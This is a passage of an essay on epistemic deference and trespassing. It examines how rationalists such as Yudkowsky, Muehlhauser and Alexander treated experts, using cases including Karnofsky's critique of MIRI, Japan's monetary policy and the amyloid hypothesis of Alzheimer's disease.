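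Under Shulman's position, an outsider could raise fewer false alarms by asking specialists the reason for a practice, since many false alarms occur because the outsider doesn't know it. This takes time, and nobody can investigate every question this way, so on most subjects a follower of Shulman would have to defer, much as Lewis recommends. Shulman's position also relies on the outsider to judge when they have learned enough. Lewis worried that people who judge experts by their arguments will decide that whoever disagrees with them is incompetent. He imagined a crank who has a mistaken proof about infinite numbers and concludes that all mathematicians are fools.

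### Experts outside their own field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses a related problem, experts who pass judgement on subjects outside their own. One example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for serious diseases. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness.

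Ballantyne says an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret it. A degree or job title is not enough. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were mistaken. By this standard, a self-taught person could be an expert, but only by acquiring the same evidence and skills.

Ballantyne thinks trespassing is common among ordinary researchers too, because many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, for instance, requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A geologist who answers confidently from geology alone is trespassing on the other fields. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) conclude in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf* that researchers who notice that they are trespassing will often have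 reason either to gain expertise in the other fields or to stop holding confident answers. The philosopher Al Mele, for example, learned enough neuroscience to judge neuroscientists' claim that free will was an illusion.

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne separates investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and thinks people can properly investigate even when they aren't competent to hold such an opinion. A reader similarly says in *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong discussion, that Ballantyne is much more concerned with people who answer another field's questions than with people who ask them. So the essay gives critics no reason to object when a programmer writes about nutrition, unless the programmer is sure of the answer without having the evidence or skills that nutrition researchers have.

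### When the experts disagree

Lewis would be unsure when a profession is divided. He thinks someone who studies macroeconomics for a few months and then joins one of its schools has added almost nothing to a dispute between people who have spent their careers on it. Yudkowsky considers a divided profession the easiest kind of case for an outsider. The last row of the table supports him up to a point. When experts are split evenly between two answers, half of them must be wrong, so an outsider whose flags would be right only 31% of the time against a solid consensus would correctly identify the wrong side 80% of the time.

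But an outsider is unlikely to be as good at spotting errors in such a dispute, because the experts would probably have settled it if the mistake were easy to see. An outsider who flags 55% of wrong views and 45% of right ones would pick the correct side only 55% of the time.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Laypeople can use some of this evidence without understanding the subject. For example, they can notice that one expert answers objections while the other avoids them, or check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would.

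Yudkowsky trusted certain economists on Japan partly because he had seen them make correct predictions before and their reasoning made sense to him, as far as he could follow it. He gave less weight to credentials. That is defensible, but track records are better evidence than an outsider's sense that an argument works, because a skilled writer can make a bad argument persuasive to people who don't know what it leaves out.

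The number of experts who agree can also be misleading. Goldman argued that another expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert just repeats what someone else thinks. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. If an assistant usually repeats a professor's views but would speak up about an obvious mistake, the assistant's agreement is some evidence that the professor hasn't made one. Rationalists who share Yudkowsky's conclusions and economists who share their supervisors' conclusions both deserve this limited credit.

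### When it is unclear who the experts are

People can also disagree about which field a question belongs to. Lewis pointed out that public health specialists know a lot about smoking but usually much less about nicotine by itself. Someone who doubts their view of nicotine may therefore not be contradicting the relevant experts, though Lewis thought a few people scattered across nearby fields would still know more than the doubter.

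Lewis also discussed astronomers who once thought that space travel was impossible. They agreed with early rocket engineers on how fast a rocket would have to accelerate, but disagreed about whether anyone could build one that accelerated that fast, and the engineers were the experts on that question. A layperson who deferred to the astronomers because they study space would have deferred to the wrong experts. Lewis suggested that in such cases it may be better to work out for yourself which smaller questions the answer depends on, and then defer to the right specialists on each.

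The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more hostile objection in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. As his title suggests, a discipline could occupy a question without having earned any authority over it. Smith overstates Ballantyne's essay when he describes it as an argument that people should stay in their lane, since Watson (2022) reads Ballantyne as holding that trespassing is usually, but not always, bad. Ballantyne also defines a field by its questions and expertise by evidence and skill, so a department can't become expert on a subject just by adding it to the syllabus. But an outsider may find it hard to tell a real authority from a squatter, and will be tempted to see specialists who disagree with them as squatters.

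### What would happen if everyone deferred

If everyone always adopted the consensus, nobody would discover that it was wrong. Universal deference can also make a consensus look stronger than it is. Suppose three equally reliable people look at the evidence separately. Adam is 80% sure of something, and Beatrice and Charlie are each 40% sure, so their average is about 53%. But if Beatrice hears Adam's view first, moves halfway towards it to 60%, and reports only that figure, the average rises to 60% because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times.

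Lewis's solution was for people to keep two estimates, one of what the evidence suggests to them personally and one of what they believe after taking everyone else's views into account. They should usually report the first, so that others can combine it with their own, and act on the second. A researcher can then spend years arguing for an unpopular theory while accepting that it is probably wrong.

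The economist Scott Sumner takes this approach, although he is one of the bloggers who convinced Yudkowsky that Japan's central bank was mistaken. Sumner thinks economists like him should argue for whatever they think is true, regardless of the consensus. But he has written that if someone made him dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy and not his own.

This removes much of the conflict between Lewis and Yudkowsky. A community that produces unorthodox ideas helps the rest of the world, even if most of the ideas are wrong, as long as its members don't all act on them as if they were established. Lewis feared that rationalists and effective altruists were instead immodest towards outside experts and deferential towards a few of their own leaders. Outsiders would then hear many confident opinions but gain little independent evidence from them.

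Keeping two figures may be hard. Lewis himself suspected that many people couldn't devote their lives to a theory they thought was probably false, and that some good researchers may need to be overconfident.

### Telling dissent from disdain

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this is not enough to justify them. They must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which includes taking specialists' opinions "and the shape of debates very seriously". This suggests a practical test for anyone who rejects an expert view:

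1. Can they state the specialists' main reasons in a way the specialists would accept?
2. Can they name a particular mistake or missing piece of evidence, and not just a general reason to distrust the field?
3. If they say that bias or bad incentives caused the mistake, is there evidence of this in the case at hand, and are they free of the same problem themselves?
4. Have they shown their argument to specialists, or tested it in some other way, and would they become less confident if it did badly?

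Someone who passes all four tests may still be wrong, but their dissent is reasonable. Someone who passes only the first is probably overconfident rather than disdainful. A disdainful person fails the first test and doesn't care, because the specialists seem too stupid or corrupt to have reasons worth learning. That person may still turn out to be right, but this wouldn't make it reasonable to have dismissed the specialists.

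The first question needs one exception, because nobody should have to master astrology before rejecting it. An outsider who doesn't know a group's reasons can rely instead on evidence that its judgements fail, as Alexander did when he preferred a formula to doctors whose diagnoses had been less accurate. But the evidence has to concern the kind of judgement in dispute. Economists' poor record of forecasting recessions, for example, wouldn't entitle Lewis's student to ignore their findings on the minimum wage.

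## What rationalists say about experts and how they take correction

The evidence about rationalists' attitude toward specialists has to come from what they say about specialists and how they react when someone corrects them. Whether they are right about a question doesn't show whether they respect the specialists who study it.

### Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky was helping to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explains why he wouldn't recommend the institute. Much of the post disputes the institute's arguments about AI, but part of it discusses the institute's attitude.

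Karnofsky thought the institute's staff and supporters believed they reasoned better than other people, and he had seen no good evidence that they did. Supporters had pointed him to the Sequences. He had read and enjoyed most of them, but he thought they didn't show that their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't show that their author could play. He wanted to see achievements, such as a successful business, a major prize or a clear innovation.

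He expected an unfounded belief of this kind to cause several problems, and thought some of them were already happening:

- The institute didn't doubt itself enough. When people rejected its arguments, it often seemed to conclude that they had "inferior general rationality", when it could have improved the arguments.
- It was too selective about whom it hired and whose feedback it took seriously, and looked for people who shared its preconceptions.
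- It was too confident in theories that nobody had tested.

"Inferior general rationality" was Karnofsky's summary of an attitude, not a quotation from the institute. But he had encountered something like that attitude. Some supporters had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings, and others thought he was relying on an "absurdity heuristic", an emotional resistance to ideas that sound wacky. He later allowed that this might have influenced him, though he had thought hard about whether it did. Even if it had, his objections would still have needed an answer.

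### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director six months earlier, read a draft of the critique. He said the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing.

In the comments, Muehlhauser listed what had changed since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, and several people checked its bank accounts. Two former employees had stolen about $118,000, in a year when its budget was about $541,000. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody from it had ever asked them for advice. He said he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts recommended, asking people who had solved the same problem, and doing what they said. Yudkowsky suggested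 that the improvements had depended on more funding. Muehlhauser answered that many of them came directly from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits, and that the real obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality".

This supports Karnofsky's complaint about feedback, since the institute had advisers and didn't use them. But other young charities may have the same problem. One commenter had watched the Wikimedia Foundation and two other organisations take years to learn the same lessons.

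In his full reply, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) admitted that the institute's staff had "often overestimated their own rationality, myself included". He still thought that they and LessWrong users were generally more rational than most people. He rejected Karnofsky's test, which judged people's reasoning by their achievements, because research had found that rationality predicts success in life only weakly and that inherited money or a strong work ethic helps more. The objection is fair, but Muehlhauser didn't offer a better test, so readers still had no evidence that the staff reasoned better than the people who rejected their arguments.

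### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying but weren't bothering to share them. In a longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that after moving to San Francisco in 2013, he learned from friends in machine learning that most of their colleagues had no particular argument against the institute's concerns. They weren't interested in the subject, or were afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it.

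In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as the institute. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and he didn't find the published criticisms convincing. He decided that no existing field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI.

If he was right, there were no experts on the institute's central question for it to ignore. But this wouldn't excuse looking down on experts in neighbouring fields, and Karnofsky didn't withdraw what he had said in 2012 about the institute's attitude, though he thought the organisation had improved since then. He still thought that much of the effective altruism movement, including the people who impressed him most, undervalued feedback from practical results. His change of mind is weaker evidence than a complete outsider's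 would be, since by 2016 he worked with many people in the movement and shared a house with one of them, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence.

### Outside reviewers at MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, review those that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers also reviewed the work. Most reviewers found it difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. One paper was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it.

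MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was true, the reviews are almost no evidence of whether it had made progress, because bad reviews were equally likely either way.

The prediction may have been reasonable, because MIRI's research was unusual and few people had the right background to judge it. Open Philanthropy had the same worry and couldn't find a better way to check. But an organisation that makes the same prediction about every outside reviewer can't learn from any of them. The favourable review of one paper suggests that an outsider with the right background could recognise good work by MIRI.

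MIRI's staff cooperated with the review and spent a lot of time on it. They also made their prediction before reading the reviews, which is more honest than explaining away bad ones afterward. Open Philanthropy's complaint about MIRI's attitude was that its "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication style had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment. The following year it renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years.

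### Philosophy as a "diseased discipline"

Muehlhauser took advice on management readily, but he had been much harsher about philosophy. In a 2011 LessWrong post, *Philosophy: A Diseased Discipline*, he wrote that large parts of the subject, including continental philosophy, often don't even try to be clear or rigorous. He thought analytic philosophy was better but relied on intuition in a way that showed "near-total ignorance of how brains work". He called mainstream philosophy "one of the last places you should look" for help with a cutting-edge problem.

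Muehlhauser (2013) was just as blunt two years later in *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*, where he guessed that 99% of philosophy was "crap" and useless for finding out what is true. His guess for physics was 88%, so his dismissal of philosophy partly reflected a low opinion of published work in general.

These are among the most contemptuous things a prominent rationalist has written about an academic field, but they don't quite amount to disdain, because Muehlhauser had looked into philosophers' reasons first. He said he had spent thousands of hours reading philosophy, and he gave specific explanations for its failures, such as journals preferring established positions and few philosophers studying cognitive science. He also praised some philosophers, including Bostrom and Daniel Dennett.

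The bigger problem is his advice to readers. He told them to ask a fellow rationalist who knew philosophy what the standard positions were, and to read only the works that seemed really useful. Readers who did this would adopt his low opinion of philosophers without having read what he had. They would also all miss the same things if the few rationalists who knew philosophy had misjudged it.

In the same post, Muehlhauser asked rationalists to behave more like academics by citing the relevant literature, using a field's standard terms and avoiding LessWrong's private vocabulary. He warned that anyone who couldn't find earlier work on their topic "almost certainly" hadn't looked hard enough. He also wished that Yudkowsky's ideas weren't spread across hundreds of blog posts in an idiosyncratic style.

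A professional philosopher, whom other readers took to be David Chalmers, replied in the comments. He thought it "perfectly healthy" for LessWrong users to mostly ignore his profession, but wanted philosophers to benefit from any good ideas the users had. He had sent five leading decision theorists Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, an account of how a rational agent should choose. None who had replied had grasped the main idea. Given who they were, he concluded that the paper wasn't clear enough. The institute later hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to explain the theory for a leading philosophy journal.

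When experts failed to understand Yudkowsky's idea, the philosopher blamed the paper and the institute paid for a better explanation, which is the opposite of the habit Karnofsky had criticised. Both took philosophers seriously as readers, though neither response required rationalists to learn anything from them.

### Alexander's respect for scientific consensus

*Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Alexander, 2017) is probably the most respectful text about experts by a well-known rationalist. Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before they were proved right. Only about three fitted the story. According to the list, for example, Svante Arrhenius barely got his degree because his idea about electrically charged atoms seemed crazy. But Alexander wrote that leading chemists were excited by the thesis,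 and that one travelled to Sweden to try to recruit Arrhenius.

Alexander thought the stereotype that rationalists were too quick to challenge scientific consensus was exaggerated but had "a core of truth". He admitted that he had once been the kind of person who shares such lists. He had repeatedly tried to defy the consensus, and each time one of three things happened:

1. He turned out to be wrong.
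2. He was right, but only a few years ahead of most scientists.
3. He had misunderstood what scientists thought, because the media or an industry had misrepresented them.

One of his examples is the replication crisis, when researchers discovered they couldn't reproduce many published findings. In 2009 he thought he had noticed a failure of science that nobody else had seen. But the medical researcher John Ioannidis had published a famous paper on the problem in 2005, and about 90% of the scientists in a later poll by the journal *Nature* agreed there was a crisis.

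The crisis also affected how other rationalists saw experts. It cast doubt on some of the psychology in the Sequences, and many rationalists became skilled at spotting weak studies, such as those with too few participants. They also came to see finding the truth as something people do together, by arguing and criticising each other's evidence. Scientists constantly criticise each other's studies, so doing this isn't disdainful in itself. But a layperson who finds flaws in a psychology paper may be tempted to feel superior to psychologists, even though psychologists themselves exposed many such flaws.

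Alexander pointed out a limit to his respect for experts. He could judge the scientific consensus only by whether it matched what seemed correct to him after looking into the subject. He may have been choosing experts who agreed with him and calling them the consensus, or adjusting his views to fit theirs. Experts are most useful to people who are wrong, but trust based on past agreement may not survive a serious disagreement.

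Alexander also advised people to keep pursuing a hunch that the consensus is wrong, even when they have good reason to think the consensus is right. Otherwise every scientist might privately doubt a theory and keep quiet because the others seemed sure. This is close to Lewis's advice to keep two estimates, and it makes Alexander's position much more modest than the stereotype of a rationalist who thinks he can outsmart any profession.

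### What a count of doctorates shows

Alexander had defended the whole community a few days earlier, in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He compared its critics to people who tell economists that nobody is perfectly rational. Economists already know this, and younger ones used it against older ones long before it became a cliché. As a psychiatrist, he often heard people complain that his profession blamed everything on patients' mothers, a complaint he thought was about forty years out of date.

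Alexander argued by analogy that outsiders who accuse rationalists of ignoring experts are repeating a criticism rationalists have already made of each other. He gave three kinds of evidence that rationalists had absorbed it. About 20% of respondents over 30 in a recent survey had PhDs, so they could hardly be rejecting academia and expertise. Many rationalists kept public lists of their mistakes or invited anonymous criticism. They also often appealed to "Chesterton's fence", the principle that you shouldn't remove a fence until you know why someone put it there.

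The PhDs count against the crude accusation that rationalists are amateurs who dislike universities, but they are weak evidence that rationalists respect other people's fields. A computer scientist with a doctorate can still think that philosophers are fools, just as Linus Pauling looked down on medical researchers. Some of the respondents may even have left academia because they thought badly of it.

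Researchers would learn more by asking the respondents with PhDs how far they trust findings in other fields, and whether they consulted a specialist the last time they wrote about one. They could then ask the same questions of people with PhDs who don't read the blogs. If both groups trusted other fields equally, critics couldn't blame the rationalist community for any disdain its members showed.

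Chesterton's fence is better evidence, because it requires people to look for reasons they haven't thought of, as Shulman advised. But someone can know the phrase without following it, for example by abandoning a practice after failing to think of a reason for it in five minutes.

Alexander is probably right that the criticisms are old, since Karnofsky had made several of them five years earlier. But a community can know about a fault for years and still have it. The analogy with economists works only if rationalists have changed as much as economics has. Alexander's essay on consensus suggests that he, the community's best-known blogger, had changed, but it doesn't show that the rest of the community had.

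### What the Sequences promise

For *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan interviewed ten people connected to small, dysfunctional groups in or near the rationalist community. The groups included the Zizians, who have been linked to six violent deaths, and Leverage Research, where some staff came to believe in demons.

Brennan, a rationalist, says the Sequences implicitly promise readers that an art of better thinking exists, that Yudkowsky's circle has worked it out, and that learning it will solve their problems and let them help shape humanity's future. Brennan says this isn't true. Some readers who believe the promise go looking for an authority who will perfect their thinking and give them a part in saving the world.

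The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew people in both groups, told Brennan that many rationalists think society's normal ways of finding the truth, including trust in scientific experts, are really bad. So they try to work things out for themselves, which some can't do well. Others start looking for somebody wiser than the experts. "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities," she said.

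If Taylor is right, people who distrust experts may come to rely on one person or a small group that nobody checks, instead of a large profession whose members check each other's work, without becoming independent thinkers. Lewis had a similar fear about rationalists and their leaders.

However, Brennan's interviews can't show how common this is, because Brennan chose people who knew about the groups that failed. Brennan describes the wider community as remarkably functional. Yudkowsky keeps his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. Brennan also credits rationalists with being right early about COVID-19 and the dangers of AI, when many people dismissed both.

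Brennan found that the groups worked better when their activities brought them into contact with the outside world, such as learning to program or writing papers for the public. They did worse when members spent many hours discussing each other's psychology. At Leverage, the teams that analysed their members' minds were more troubled than the one developing a cryptocurrency. Karnofsky had made a similar point about the Singularity Institute, which he thought avoided tests it might fail. Programmers can see that they have made a mistake when their program crashes, whether or not they respect experts, but people who discuss a theory of human nature only with fellow believers can go years without noticing its errors.

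### Whose corrections count

Defenders often answer accusations of arrogance by saying that rationalists take criticism well, and Karnofsky's critique is their best example. According to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*, it became the most upvoted article ever on LessWrong. It later had 329 points, compared with 69 for Muehlhauser's reply. Few organisations have supporters who would so strongly applaud someone advising donors not to fund the organisation. Effective altruist groups have also offered large cash prizes for criticism of their work.

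But readers can upvote a post because they value it without changing their minds. Karnofsky was also not a typical outsider. He had read most of the Sequences, agreed with nearly everything in them, and found the community's way of talking natural and appealing. At the time he worried that he and the community were giving too much weight to arguments "expressed in a particular kind of language". Paul Christiano, whose long list of disagreements with Yudkowsky also appeared on a forum close to the community, is even more of an insider.

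The evidence shows that rationalists welcome criticism from people who argue as they do, which is roughly what Weyl concluded when he took back his attack on them. This is a virtue, because many groups punish their own dissenters, but it does little to correct mistakes that the whole community shares. Outsiders who lack the community's vocabulary or a famous name are probably less welcome.

Forum comments are also a weaker check than academic peer review, because a commenter can't stop a flawed post from appearing and few readers will follow a long argument through the replies. But anyone can read the comments, and a critic whom a journal would never ask to review a paper can point out a mistake within an hour.

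### How far a correction spreads

People can accept a correction and learn very little from it. Suppose a rationalist holds many unorthodox scientific opinions and expects 90% of them to be right, and is about as sure of that figure as if nine out of ten earlier opinions had proved right. Specialists then pick five of the opinions at random and show that all are wrong. If the rationalist gives up only those five, they will still expect 90% of the others to be right. If they also treat the five failures as evidence about their own judgement, their record is in effect nine right out of fifteen, and they should expect only about 60% of the rest to be right. Their estimate should fall less if the specialists picked those five because they looked wrong.

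People who politely concede each time they are corrected can seem open-minded even if they learn only that they were wrong on that point. One LessWrong user who had studied Alzheimer's disease persuaded every member they debated about it, but doubted that one of them had become less confident in general.

Other rationalists have drawn broader lessons from their mistakes. Muehlhauser concluded from the institute's management failures that he and the rest of its staff had overestimated their rationality. Alexander became more respectful of scientists in general after losing arguments on several subjects. Both made these admissions publicly.

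Muehlhauser's new humility didn't extend to philosophy, a field he still had a low opinion of and in which rationalists had their own theories. He followed expert advice on bookkeeping and fundraising, where he had no rival theory. People defer most easily on subjects they don't care much about, so deference about bookkeeping is weak evidence of how rationalists treat specialists who contradict their favourite ideas.

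## Disputes with experts outside AI and how they turned out

In the discussion where Lewis set out his two claims, a defender of Yudkowsky argued that Yudkowsky and his circle had been right often enough to show that strong modesty is a mistake. Lewis disagreed, crediting rationalists with one big success, about AI, and little else. He noted that *Inadequate Equilibria* offers only two weak examples of Yudkowsky successfully overruling experts. The book also reports a case, involving the diet writer Gary Taubes, that went against Yudkowsky.

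Yudkowsky has referred to his "amazing bet-losing capability". Another participant contrasted him with Caplan, who almost always bets on the consensus view and had won every bet until then. Shulman criticized Yudkowsky but thought he had some striking successes. None of them had a full list of his disagreements with experts, so they argued from the cases they remembered. Those cases can at least show how carefully rationalists read before disagreeing.

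### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's main example of knowing better than an institution was his view that the Bank of Japan had created too little money for years, at a cost of trillions of dollars in lost growth. He took this view from economics bloggers, especially Scott Sumner, whom he trusted over the central bank. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. Yudkowsky wrote that Japan's real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, after a downward trend. He treated this as a rare test of an outsider's advice, since governments seldom follow it.

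Some economists disagreed with the Bank. Besides Sumner, Paul Krugman thought Kuroda's policy had worked to some extent, although the two have very different views about what monetary policy can do. Yudkowsky had sided with some specialists against others, which by his own theory is much easier than beating all of them.

More than five years after the book came out, Matthew Barnett checked its figures against official Japanese data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. He also saw little effect on unemployment. The Bank of Japan did not sustain its 2% inflation target until at least 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because the government had raised sales tax.

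Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had presented the case as a clear success when the data didn't show one. He did not conclude that the Bank had been right. He also did not strongly disagree with Sumner's views on monetary policy, and he still accepted most of the book's main claims.

Sumner replied that the policy had boosted real GDP, though he thought "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive. He pointed out that share prices had risen as if investors expected faster growth, and that unemployment had fallen well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Japan's working-age population was also growing much more slowly than before, so steady growth could hide an improvement. For example, if an economy grows by 1% a year before and after a policy change, but its workforce goes from stable to shrinking by 1% a year, growth in output per worker rises from 1% to about 2%. Sumner concluded that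 Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong, with evidence as cursory as Yudkowsky's.

Japan produces roughly $5 trillion of goods and services a year. If its economy had run 4% below capacity for ten years, it would have lost 40% of a year's output, or about $2 trillion, so the claim of "trillions" in losses isn't absurd. But closing a 4% gap over four years should add about one percentage point a year to growth, and Barnett put real growth from 2013 to 2017 at about 1% a year. So either Japan would have stopped growing without the new policy, or most of the gap stayed open, or the gap was never that large.

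Some readers preferred the second explanation. They argued that inflation had stayed so low that the Bank can't have done everything Yudkowsky and Sumner wanted, so Yudkowsky should have marked his prediction as untested rather than correct. Barnett had some sympathy with the idea that the Bank hadn't gone far enough, but he thought that even a partial cure for a problem costing trillions should have had a large, noticeable effect.

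Yudkowsky may also have used the wrong test, because Sumner's theory is mainly about nominal GDP, which is total spending before adjusting for inflation. One reader argued that Kuroda did raise nominal GDP growth, so Yudkowsky had chosen the right economist but misunderstood what would confirm Sumner's theory. Barnett drew a similar lesson, that an outsider has to find the right blogger and also interpret the blogger correctly.

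Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the Bank of Japan was only an example of a theory about incentives, which doesn't depend on it. They are right about the theory, but the book also claims that a careful reader of blogs can reach this kind of conclusion without agonising self-doubt, and in this case such a reader got a basic fact about Japan's economy wrong.

### Alzheimer's disease

Most Alzheimer's researchers accept some version of the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-β builds up in the brain. Many rationalists have scorned it. David Schneider-Joseph, a former SpaceX and Google engineer who now works in AI safety, complained on LessWrong that members had strong opinions about the disease and disdain for the scientists studying it, but "very superficial engagement with the relevant scientific literature". He said he had persuaded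 every member he debated about Alzheimer's, perhaps five to ten people.

One of these debates was with John Wentworth, a well-known alignment researcher, who had written that the evidence linking amyloid to Alzheimer's was only correlational. Schneider-Joseph answered that certain mutations in three genes increase the production of amyloid and virtually always cause the disease. Wentworth guessed, without opening the studies, that the researchers had diagnosed Alzheimer's from the amyloid itself, which would mean they had proved only that the mutations cause amyloid. But carriers of these mutations usually develop memory problems at around 45, and nearly always by 60. Researchers were so surprised by one carrier who stayed well until her seventies that they wrote a paper about her.

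Wentworth then thanked Schneider-Joseph for the corrections and acknowledged that he had never gone very deep into the literature. He had looked closely at one much-cited paper from the early 1990s, which did have the flaw he described, but he had treated that flaw as a fault in the field. He also had a better argument, that drugs which remove amyloid don't cure dementia.

Astral Codex Ten later gave the orthodox view a much larger audience. Scott Alexander had noticed that he only ever heard the amyloid hypothesis attacked, though the field's leading scientists supposedly believed it, and he asked for someone to defend it. In 2025 he published the reply by Schneider-Joseph, in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*. The essay argues for a chain of causes:

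1. Amyloid builds up for 15 years or more without obvious symptoms.
2. It causes a second protein, tau, to misfold and spread through the brain. Most people develop a little misfolded tau as they age, but it usually stays in a few regions.
3. The tau kills brain cells, and people lose the abilities that depended on them. Memory usually goes first because tau reaches the regions responsible for it early.

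Genetics provides the main evidence for the first link. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and two-thirds of them have Alzheimer's by age 60. Dozens of mutations in that gene alone cause early and severe forms of the disease. These inherited forms make up only about 1% of cases, but they follow almost the same course as ordinary Alzheimer's. Schneider-Joseph compares the inherited and ordinary forms to two very similar bank robberies on the same day in one town, where a camera has identified the robber in one.

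The chain also explains several facts that sceptics cite. Dementia matches the location of tau more closely than the location of amyloid because tau does the damage. Many healthy people have amyloid because they are still in the first stage. Drugs that clear amyloid slow the disease by only about 30% because patients get them after tau has begun to spread.

Schneider-Joseph says Alzheimer's isn't his field. After studying it for six months, he thought the amyloid hypothesis was "basically completely solid", a more confident view than some specialists hold. In *Fallacies in Neuroscience* (2022), Karl Herrup, a neurobiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, accused his own field of turning a reasonable hypothesis into dogma. He argued that amyloid appearing before tau doesn't show that it causes tau, since grey hair can also appear before tau without causing it. He also argued that companies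 and funders had too much invested in the idea to give it up, and asked what experimental result would make its supporters abandon it.

Schneider-Joseph, an amateur, made his view easier to correct by saying what would refute it. He predicted that within 12 years a treatment aimed only at amyloid would slow cognitive decline by at least 75% in a large, rigorous trial. He would consider himself refuted if a drug safely cleared amyloid from people who had no symptoms yet but made no substantial progress towards that figure.

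### The state of Alzheimer's research in 2026

The drug trials have not settled the argument. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies covering 17 trials and 20,342 participants. The reviewers concluded that after 18 months the drugs probably made little or no difference to memory and thinking, and that future research should focus on other targets. They also found brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on a placebo.

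Patients on the drugs scored an average of 0.11 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests than patients on a placebo. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient on one of the drugs would do better than a randomly chosen patient on a placebo about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Many specialists objected to how the reviewers combined the trials. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026), 12 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had missed their main goals, and only two tested lecanemab or donanemab, the drugs doctors now prescribe. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that averaging failures with successes was bound to make the successes look weak. Schneider-Joseph had already argued that several of the failed drugs barely cleared amyloid, so their failure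 was weak evidence about whether amyloid matters.

Robert Howard, a psychiatrist at the same university, thought the benefits were tiny even in the individual trials, at around 2% of the range of the tests. Schneider-Joseph later described much the same results as a slowing of about 30%. Both can be right, because the drugs made a difference of about half a point on an 18-point scale, which is under 3%, but patients on a placebo declined by only about 1.5 points in 18 months. Half a point is therefore a third of the decline that a perfect drug could have prevented. Howard's figure is a better guide to whether a patient would notice the benefit, and Schneider-Joseph's is a better guide to whether amyloid helps to cause the disease.

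Diranersen, an experimental drug that reduces the brain's production of tau, had better results. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that after 96 weeks patients on the lowest dose had declined 38% less than those who had started on a placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the 18-point scale. ABC News' *Experimental Alzheimer's drug shows some promise as researchers hunt new approaches* (2026) explains that the trial missed its planned goal because the researchers had expected higher doses to work better. The trial had about 400 participants, and a larger one is due to start in 2027.

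Schneider-Joseph's essay had already named this drug as promising, since blocking tau should help whether or not amyloid sets it off. The result, if it holds up, therefore would not prove that the field wasted decades on amyloid, though some people will take it that way. According to ABC News, many scientists still believe that amyloid eventually triggers the tau tangles, though nobody knows exactly what causes the disease.

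New five-year data on lecanemab also looked encouraging. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that people who stayed on the drug were 36% less likely to progress to the next stage of Alzheimer's. This is weaker evidence than a trial because the researchers compared these people with separate groups of untreated patients, who may have differed in other ways.

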